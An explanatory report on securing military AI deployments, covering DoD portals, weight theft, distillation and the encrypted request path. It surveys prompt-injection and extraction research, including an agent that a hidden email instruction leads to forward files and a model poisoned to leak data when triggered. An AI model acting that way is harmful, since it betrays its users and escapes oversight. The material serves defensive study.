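# Securing military AI systems: encrypted interfaces, access controls and sharing with allies

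## Military AI systems and how people reach them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence ranging from software that identifies vehicles in drone video to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. For a long time they built such software in their own laboratories or ordered it from defence contractors. Now they also run commercial models, similar to those civilians use, on military networks, some of which carry secret information. Securing such a system means preventing thieves from copying the model, data from leaking, and people from using the system for unapproved purposes.

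Most public detail concerns the US Department of Defense (DoD). An executive order of 5 September 2025 rebranded it as the Department of War, but the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) treats the new name as a secondary designation, and only Congress can change the legal name.

### The parts of a deployed system

The core of a military AI system is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the AI model. They are stored in files like any other data. A developer needs months of heavy computing to produce them, but anyone who can access the files and has a large enough disk can copy them and run the model.

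A model's weights must be loaded onto a server to run, and a large model needs racks of specialised processors. For classified work, those racks must be in a secure facility. James Mazol, DoD's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol wants Congress to pay for government-owned data centres that contractors would operate, and he also wants servers in containers close to the troops. Each container that runs a model locally would hold its own copy of the weights.

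A ministry can let a million people use an AI model without giving them its weights, because ordinary users' software only sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for programs to communicate. Each request contains the question, any accompanying text and some proof of who is asking, and the answer comes back through the API. Operators usually place an API gateway in front of the model, a server that checks, limits and records every request.

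The user sees an application, such as a chat window or a map with a text box beside it. The application puts together the request that goes to the model. When an officer asks for a summary of a report, the application attaches the report, so a fault in the application can send the model text that it should not have sent.

A commercial model's training data does not include the latest intelligence reports, so a military deployment usually also needs a document store. Software searches the store for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search runs with broader permissions than the user has, the answer can contain material the user is not authorized to read.

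An agent is a model that runs in a loop and calls tools. The model outputs an instruction, such as a database query, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next instruction. A chatbot's mistake gives the user bad text, but an agent's mistake may lead to an action, such as sending a file, before the user notices.

### Classification, clearance and markings

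The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Controlled unclassified information ranks below these levels, but law or policy still restricts it. It includes personnel records and many technical drawings.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see specific information at that level, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their current work requires it. For example, a submarine analyst with a top secret clearance is not entitled to see top secret files about informants unrelated to the analyst's work. For especially sensitive projects, DoD runs special access programs, which add further restrictions.

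A releasability marking shows which nations may receive a piece of information. NOFORN prohibits release to any foreign national, even those their own governments have vetted. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries.

Much depends on these labels being right, and DoD is unhappy with how it handles them. In October 2026 it launched a pilot that uses AI to manage classification, with a memo that blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Language models make correct labeling harder because they can combine a NOFORN paragraph and a releasable one into a single answer, which carries no marking unless the application adds one.

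### Impact Levels

DoD assigns Impact Levels (IL) to cloud computing environments based on how sensitive the data in them may be. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified work and covers environments that store and process sensitive, non-public data, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. IL6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

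Terms for anything above that level are less precise. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* ties it to cloud environments for top secret and other critical national security information. DoD officials use the term in their own press releases.

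An impact level (IL) applies to the hosting environment, so a company whose chatbot runs at IL5 needs a separate installation to serve users at IL6. Approval at either level does not mean that the model's answers are correct.

### GenAI.mil

DoD opened GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI portal, on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced the launch in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The portal runs at IL5, and DoD offered it to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Mazol recalled that when the second Trump administration began, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, much of it "homebrew" from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory.

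Use of the portal grew quickly. The War Department reported in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that more than 1.3 million people had used it by 1 May 2026, and Kelley (2026) put the figure at almost 1.7 million by 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On 22 September Mazol still gave a total of 1.7 million, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Two days later, Graham (2026) cited a senior official for a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever logged in, so at least one of these figures is wrong or out of date. Mazol's is probably the outdated one, since it matches the July count. On either figure, more than half the workforce has tried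 the portal.

Counts of agents are even rougher. One official gave a figure of 100,000 in April, while the 1 May release gave "hundreds of thousands". Some of the work on the portal is mundane. A person familiar with OpenAI's version gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms.

The number of users grew faster than the choice of models. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. It went live on 31 August, alongside xAI's Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, but a dispute between the company and DoD over limits on military use ended the plan. People reach the portal's three models by logging in to it, and one official complained that there was no API access as of September.

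The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which launched GenAI.mil, became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The new name marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. In its announcement, DoD listed the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform among the programs that the SIO supports. It didn't mention GenAI.mil, but it promised that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". The GenAI.mil task force was still part of the CDAO in July, so the SIO almost certainly runs the portal now. In late November the office's website listed two leaders, Cameron Stanley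 and deputy Andy Mapes, and no one else.

### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described a mix of open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use", a phrase that featured in the dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic is not on the list, although its model was the first from a leading developer to run on these networks.

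An agreement does not mean that a system is in use yet. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorisation to deploy. DoD gave no dates. In September Mazol said the department was "going to proliferate" leading models to SIPR, its secret network, to JWICS, its top secret network, and to special access programs. By then, though, ChatGPT and Grok were already in use in at least one classified system.

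### The Maven Smart System

That system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for DoD. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. Google worked on the project early and left in 2018 after its employees protested. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so parts of it are Palantir's own account.

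Maven displays a map that merges feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and human analysts are responsible for checking these labels. When a user selects a target, the software compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the effects without leaving the program. Before Maven, analysts carried findings between separate systems, sometimes on paper.

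Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Its tools include Maven Threads, which works on documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants with an organisation's own information and tools. The underlying model comes from a different company. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language abilities until the dispute with Anthropic. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had earlier explained that integrating with classified systems takes a lot of work, and that DoD had relied on a single supplier.

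Maven also has a feature for sharing information with allies, called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. It tracks the rules on what the United States may show to foreigners, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. Its policy library includes a language model, so if the feature works as Palantir describes, officials already use one to help apply these rules.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Mazol gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September. The war against Iran took place between those two dates. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, and Stanley has given a figure of 13,000 in 38 days. An assessment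 of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match one from the Iraq war with more than 2,000. These numbers measure volume and speed, not how often the targets were the right ones, and several come from officials who are asking Congress for more money.

### What people disagree about

Maven combines a government's data, a contractor's software and another company's model in one system. Much of the debate over securing military AI starts from this combination.

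Security specialists disagree about where to apply protection. Some would put the model and its data on an air-gapped national network, which has no connection to outside networks. Others prefer data-centric security, which attaches labels and encryption to each data object so the protection moves with the data.

Developers and armed forces disagree over who should control a model once it runs on a military network. A developer may want to limit what its model does or keep monitoring it, but commanders do not want a supplier to be able to refuse them during an operation.

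NATO members already use Maven, and coalition partners who fight together need to see much of the same information. But each new partner adds another place from which data or model weights can leak. Governments have to decide whether to give allies access only to finished reports, to the application and its documents, or to the model itself.

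## What can be stolen and what can be misused

Threats to a military AI system differ in how much access an attacker needs and how much the attacker gains. A thief who wants to copy the weights must get into the servers that hold them or bribe someone who can. A rival who wants to imitate the model needs only accounts and many questions. Someone who wants to mislead the model may need no access, just a way to put a document where the model will read it. Stealing the weights gives the attacker the whole model, while a planted document might yield one leaked file or one wrong answer.

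The best-documented leaks, copying campaigns and experiments all involve commercial AI, so conclusions about armed forces are partly inference. But governments have lost other kinds of secrets. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public, so the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that military AI is secure.

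### Theft of the weights

For RAND's study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model, in nine categories. The vast majority have real-world precedents. Some exploit everyday failures, such as unpatched software or a forgotten, less secure copy of the model. Others involve bribery, eavesdropping or a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. A defender who closes one route still has to deal with the others.

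Stealing a trained model has a large payoff because the thief avoids the cost of training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring around the model).

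By 2024 at least one leading model had leaked irreversibly, and RAND considered a second case arguable. The models came from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The experts in the RAND study, who disagreed about much else, generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An indictment is only an accusation, and the trade secrets may not have included model weights.

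The study was written with companies in mind, and some of the attack routes it lists are more likely in a war. Armed break-in and military takeover are remote dangers for a data centre in Virginia, but capture is an ordinary risk for the containers of servers that Mazol wants close to the troops. Anyone who captured a container would also get the model weights inside it.

RAND also proposed five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the attacker classes with their approximate staff and budgets.

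| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of protection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Software interfaces that make copying the weights harder |
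| SL4 | Leading state cyber units on standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to top secret |

Armed forces have to plan for the attackers at SL4 and SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. A classified network already provides some of what is missing, including vetted staff and separation from the internet, but it does not by itself provide the specialised hardware that RAND wanted between a working model and everyone who queries it.

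These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Staged thefts, in which a team with a state's skills tries to take the weights from a working installation, would help settle these disagreements. The SL4 benchmark already includes such attempts, but results from a classified network would probably stay secret.

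Theft is not a concern for an open model, because its developer publishes the weights. DoD's May 2026 agreements cover some open-source models, and the risk with these is that someone may have altered the copy DoD uses.

### Learning a model from its answers

An attacker without access to the weights may still be able to reconstruct a model or its abilities from its outputs, which is called model extraction. Distillation does this by training another model on those outputs.

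Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered weights through a commercial API. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a list of *h* numbers, and its last layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but *h* is a few thousand, and the scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, whatever the model is asked. With enough sets of scores, an attacker can work out the number of directions, which gives the model's width, and *W* itself, up to an unknown linear transformation.

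Researchers recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. They recovered only the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200, and estimated that recovering its full last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the work in advance. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, on which the method also worked, it has about 131 million of some 7 billion, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that no earlier method for extracting other kinds of neural network scales to production language models. They showed that an API can leak weights, but a thief who wants the whole model still has to gain access to the files.

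A model can be distilled, meaning that another model is trained on its outputs, without access to its files. In February 2026 three US developers described such campaigns against their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

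The US government backed these accounts on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes this awareness from government direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development.

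Chinese officials have also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official whom Reuters cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). That description is largely undisputed. Distillation is not illegal, and Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate". The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, pointed out that the borrowing goes both ways, since US developers now build products on Chinese open models. The parallel is weak, because developers of open models publish the weights for others to use.

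It is harder to tell how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies called it the core of how the six companies build models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counting exchanges cannot settle this, because even a few good answers can improve a model substantially. DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the traffic that Anthropic counted. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Training the same model with and without the American answers would measure the effect, but only the Chinese companies have the data to do that for their own products.

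Distillers have little reason to attack the military copy of a model. The models on GenAI.mil come from companies that also sell to the public, and a public account is much easier to get than a DoD login. Sealing off the military copy does nothing to stop distillation of the commercial version. The exception would be a model trained further on military data, because its special abilities exist nowhere else.

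*NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, from Intelligence Community News, summarises an NSA announcement that includes DoD's national security systems among those affected. The summary mentions no incident on such a system. The military harm it describes is indirect, in that better Chinese models strengthen China's armed forces and its cyberattacks.

The defence against distillation could also harm legitimate users. The agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that every customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Anthropic looks for high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as signs of distillation, and a military staff that processes thousands of similar reports could show much the same pattern.

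### Leaks and misuse by people with a login

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report growing concern at leading AI companies that coding assistants and research tools with overly broad permissions might reveal restricted projects to other staff. The concern also applies to DoD, which plans to put models on its special access programs.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models and got them to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Attempts to obtain confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time on average when the attacker addressed the model directly, and 29.8% when the attacker planted the request in other material the model read. Ordinary users don't try that hard, and the contest did not involve military systems. But even a 7.8% success rate is too high for instructions to the model to replace access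 control. It is safer to check permissions before the search, so that the model never receives documents the user isn't allowed to see.

Permission checks do not stop people who are allowed to see information but want it for the wrong purpose. For example, a clerk with access to personnel records might use an AI assistant to look up a former partner. The assistant also increases the damage one dishonest person can do, because a single request can search and summarise more files than anyone could read in a day.

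A developer's filters are of limited use against misuse by insiders. They can screen for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, but whether a military request is proper often depends on who is asking. A targeting officer and a supply clerk could submit the same question about a building, and the text would not show which of them had orders to ask. The evidence on this threat is mostly expert opinion. RAND left insiders out of its SL2 threat model, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

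### Instructions hidden in documents

When an agent reads an email for a user, the model receives the user's request and the email as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions. An adversary can write an instruction into the email, and the agent may carry it out. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is a particular problem for intelligence services because they routinely read text from hostile sources, such as captured files, intercepted messages and foreign websites.

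Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing without hinting at it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

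Other tests produced far higher success rates. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested hidden instructions against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed instructions worked on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks. When the researchers could revise the instructions over up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

Much of the gap comes from counting attempts in one study and tasks in the other. An adversary who can keep trying may well succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If attempts were independent, an attack that works 0.5% of the time would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At 8.5% per attempt, success would be almost certain.

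How often an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that aim for a fixed action unrelated to the user's task with attacks that aim for a wrong result close to what the user asked for. On one standard set of tasks, attackers got GPT-5.6 Sol to take the fixed action 2.3% of the time within three attempts, but steered it to a wrong result 32.4% of the time. *BrowseSafe++* found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 5, where attacks that only changed the answer worked in 41% of cases, against 8% for attacks that had to change something in an application. For a targeting staff, a false detail in a summary is therefore more likely than an agent sending files to a stranger, and it is harder to notice.

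Developers have made progress. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. But on a second set of tasks in *On Task, Off Track*, attackers steered the same model to a wrong result 16.5% of the time within three attempts. Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, it reports, the breach rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

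Low compromise rates need checking too. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model acting as judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was much lower, at 3.2%, only because a spending cap had cut its runs short.

Which of these rates applies to a military agent depends largely on whether the attacker can see how the agent responds. An adversary who plants text in a document cannot see how an agent on a secret network reacts, and so cannot revise the attack. The lower rates are therefore more likely to apply. However, the adversary may be able to rehearse on the public version of the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several model families, although 95 of the successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen did not work on any closed model. DoD could narrow the range by running such tests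 on its own agents, with their actual tools and documents.

### Poisoned data and altered models

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data, weights or surrounding software before the model reaches the armed forces. The model then works normally until a particular input sets off the planted behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an adversary might poison training data so that a deployed model collects or sends out protected information when triggered.

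The experts consulted thought that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could feasibly compromise the open-source software that most AI development depends on. They rated tampering with hardware as much harder for less capable attackers. DoD cannot infer from these feasibility ratings how many of its models, if any, someone has altered.

An operator can detect later changes to a model file by comparing it with the developer's original. The comparison can't detect poisoning during training, because the original is poisoned too. Testing can detect it only if the testers happen to use the input that triggers the hidden behavior. DoD's use of open models and several suppliers makes poisoning a more pressing threat, and the fear that a supplier might sabotage its own model is part of the dispute over who should control a model after delivery.

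The table below sets out what each attack requires, what it yields and which control addresses it most directly.

| Threat | Access needed | What is lost | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by outsiders | A way into the servers, a backup or a supplier | The whole model, usable without its safety stack | Few copies, in isolated and encrypted storage |
| Theft of weights by insiders | Authorised access to the files | The same | Few people with access, interfaces that block copying |
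| Extraction | An API that exposes detailed token scores | The model's width and part of its weights | Restrictions on the scores an API returns |
| Distillation | Accounts and many queries | Abilities, but not the weights | Detection of coordinated accounts, query limits |
| Leakage through answers | An ordinary login | Documents the user is not entitled to see | Permission checks before the document search |
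| Misuse by an authorised person | An ordinary login | Information or abilities put to an unapproved use | Logs tied to named users, checks on purpose |
| Hidden instructions | A way to place text in something the agent reads | Files, correct answers, control over actions | Narrow tool permissions, human approval of important actions |
| Poisoned data or altered models | A hand in the training data, weights or software | Trust in the model's output | Checks on origin, comparison with the original, testing |

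## How a request to the model is encrypted, authenticated and logged

Many defences against leaks, misuse and theft sit on the path between the user and the model. People who disagree about sealed networks, or about how much say a developer should keep, want much the same equipment there. DoD does not publish detailed designs for GenAI.mil or Maven, so this section describes the usual arrangement for a government system. A real installation may merge some steps or add others.

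Suppose an analyst on the secret network wants a summary of a ten-page report about a port. The request travels from the analyst's terminal to an application, then to the API gateway, then to the server that runs the model. The answer comes back the same way.

### The smart card

The analyst first inserts a smart card into the terminal and types a PIN. DoD staff use a Common Access Card for unclassified systems and a separate card for the secret network. The card's chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. It also holds a certificate, in which a DoD authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the analyst. At login, the chip signs data from the server with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

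This removes the need for a password, the credential thieves steal most often. A fake login page doesn't help them either, because a signature made for one connection doesn't work on another. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the NSA and partner agencies, recommends this kind of phishing-resistant login for AI systems.

But a login only shows that someone had the card and knew the PIN. If malware controls the terminal, it can send its own questions while the card is in the reader, and the server will treat them as the analyst's. The card also doesn't show that the analyst's current work involves ports.

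### The encrypted connection

The terminal connects to the application through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the connection starts like this:

1. The terminal sends a list of the algorithms it supports and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything from here on.
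3. The server sends its certificate and a signature over the messages so far, which proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The server also asks for a certificate, and the terminal sends the analyst's, with a signature from the card.
5. Both sides confirm that they saw the same messages, and the request goes through.

Step 4 makes authentication mutual, which means the client and server each prove their identity with a certificate. Ordinary websites skip this step because they don't need a certificate from every visitor.

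The key exchange in the first two steps lets the terminal and the server agree on a secret even if someone is listening. Both know a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The terminal picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the terminal sends 8 and the server sends 19, and an eavesdropper sees only those two numbers. Both machines then compute the shared secret, 2.

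With numbers this small, anyone can find *a* by trial and error. Real systems mostly use elliptic curves, which work the same way but use points on a curve instead of powers. On a 256-bit curve such as P-256 or X25519, the best published method for an ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find *a*, far more than any machine could carry out. Once the two sides share a secret, they use a cipher, usually AES, to encrypt the traffic and detect any change to it.

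Both machines discard *a* and *b* when the connection ends, so someone who recorded the traffic and later stole the server's private key still could not read the recording. They could read it if they broke the key exchange itself, which is why the choice of algorithm matters.

An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can still see which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they send. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described an attack, Whisper Leak, that inferred the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted packets as the answer streamed back word by word. Padding the packets with random data makes this attack harder.

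TLS protects only one connection at a time. The application decrypts the analyst's request, adds the report and opens a new connection to the gateway, using its own certificate. The gateway then decrypts the request again. Anyone who controls either machine can read the report, however strong the encryption between them.

### The access token

After login, an identity service issues an access token, a short signed file that accompanies each request. The token lists the user, the service that should accept it, its expiry time and its scopes, which are the operations it permits. The analyst's token might permit querying the model and searching an archive of port reports, but not changing settings or exporting documents in bulk.

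Tokens commonly last from a few minutes to an hour. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires, unless the operator has tied it to the client's certificate so that the gateway rejects it on any connection that doesn't use that certificate. A short lifetime also limits how long users may still get in after their access ends, because a gateway often checks only the token's signature and not the user's current status with the identity service.

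Scopes are coarse, so permission to search the port archive covers every paragraph in it, including any this analyst shouldn't see, unless the archive applies finer rules, such as attribute-based access control (ABAC). The token also helps only if the application passes it to the archive instead of searching under its own account.

Limiting the scope of a token, meaning the actions it permits, matters more when agents are involved. Suppose an agent that sorts an analyst's mail has one token for both reading and sending, and a message contains a hidden instruction to forward a file. The token is genuine, the certificate is valid, and the connection is encrypted, so the file goes out. A separate token for each tool would prevent this, as long as the mail-sorting agent never receives the one for sending. The token should also name both the analyst and the agent, or investigators won't know which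 of them acted.

### The gateway

The API gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and scopes, and rejects the request if any of them is wrong. The joint guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends authentication, authorisation, encrypted connections and checks on all input for any AI system with an exposed API. It also recommends returning only the data a task requires. The researchers who recovered part of an OpenAI model through its API needed detailed token scores, which a gateway can remove from every answer.

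The next control limits the size and number of requests. These limits stop a faulty script from tying up the model and slow down distillation, but they do little about a patient insider. At ten pages a request, a limit of 60 requests an hour still lets one person put 4,800 pages through the model in an eight-hour shift. A lower limit would hinder honest analysts with a lot to read.

The gateway can also screen the text for known attacks. An input filter, usually using another, smaller model, judges which passages look like hidden instructions, and it will miss some of them. The filter has to make this judgment because language models don't separate commands from data. Programmers avoid a similar problem with databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

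### The model's run and the output filter

The gateway passes the request to the model server over another mutually authenticated connection. There the software turns the question and the report into tokens, and the processors compute the answer from them. To save time, servers often process several users' requests together and keep intermediate results for reuse. A bug in either step could send one user another's data. ChatGPT had this kind of failure in March 2023, when a bug in a caching library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Encrypted connections did not prevent it, because the service itself sent the wrong data to properly logged-in users.

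Before the system sends an answer, an output filter may search it for classification markings, personal data or a forbidden tool command. These filters work well on fixed patterns, such as an identity number or the word NOFORN, but they are poor at detecting meaning, so they may miss a secret paragraph that the model has reworded. Streaming makes filtering harder because the filter must either hold back the answer until it is complete or release the first sentences before checking the rest.

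An agent's actions are easier to check than its text. A filter can reject a command to send email to an address outside the network, but it can't determine whether a summary is honest.

### The log entry

The gateway logs the user, time, machine and authentication token for each request, along with the input and output. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. Intermediate states matter for agents because an agent's final reply may leave out the step that went wrong. The guidance also recommends being able to block a suspect user immediately and, in a serious incident, to cut all inbound connections to the model.

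Logs let an investigator identify a clerk who looked up a former partner, perhaps weeks afterwards, but they don't block the search itself. Fear of being caught may deter others. Both uses depend on entries that name a person. If the application contacts the gateway under a shared account and doesn't pass on the analyst's identity, the log shows 50,000 requests from "Maven" but not which analyst made each one.

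An administrator who misuses the system might also try to delete the evidence. To make tampering detectable, the log software can store a hash of the previous entry with each new one. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. If an entry is altered or removed, the hash stored with the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Copying the log to a machine that the administrator doesn't control is safer still.

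Full logs create a new target, because a year of prompts from an intelligence staff would reveal what the staff knows, doesn't know and is planning. The log therefore needs the same classification and protection as the most sensitive report attached to any request. Whether the developer may read the log is part of the dispute over who controls a deployed model.

### Keys for the stored weights

The model weights remain on a disk when the server is off, and backup disks also hold copies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting these copies, as well as outputs and logs, with keys kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without releasing them.

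Usually, one key encrypts the model's weights, and a master key inside the hardware security module (HSM) encrypts that key. The disk holds the encrypted weights and the encrypted key. When the model server starts, it identifies itself to the HSM and sends the encrypted key. The HSM decrypts the key and returns it, and the server uses it to decrypt the weights and load them into memory.

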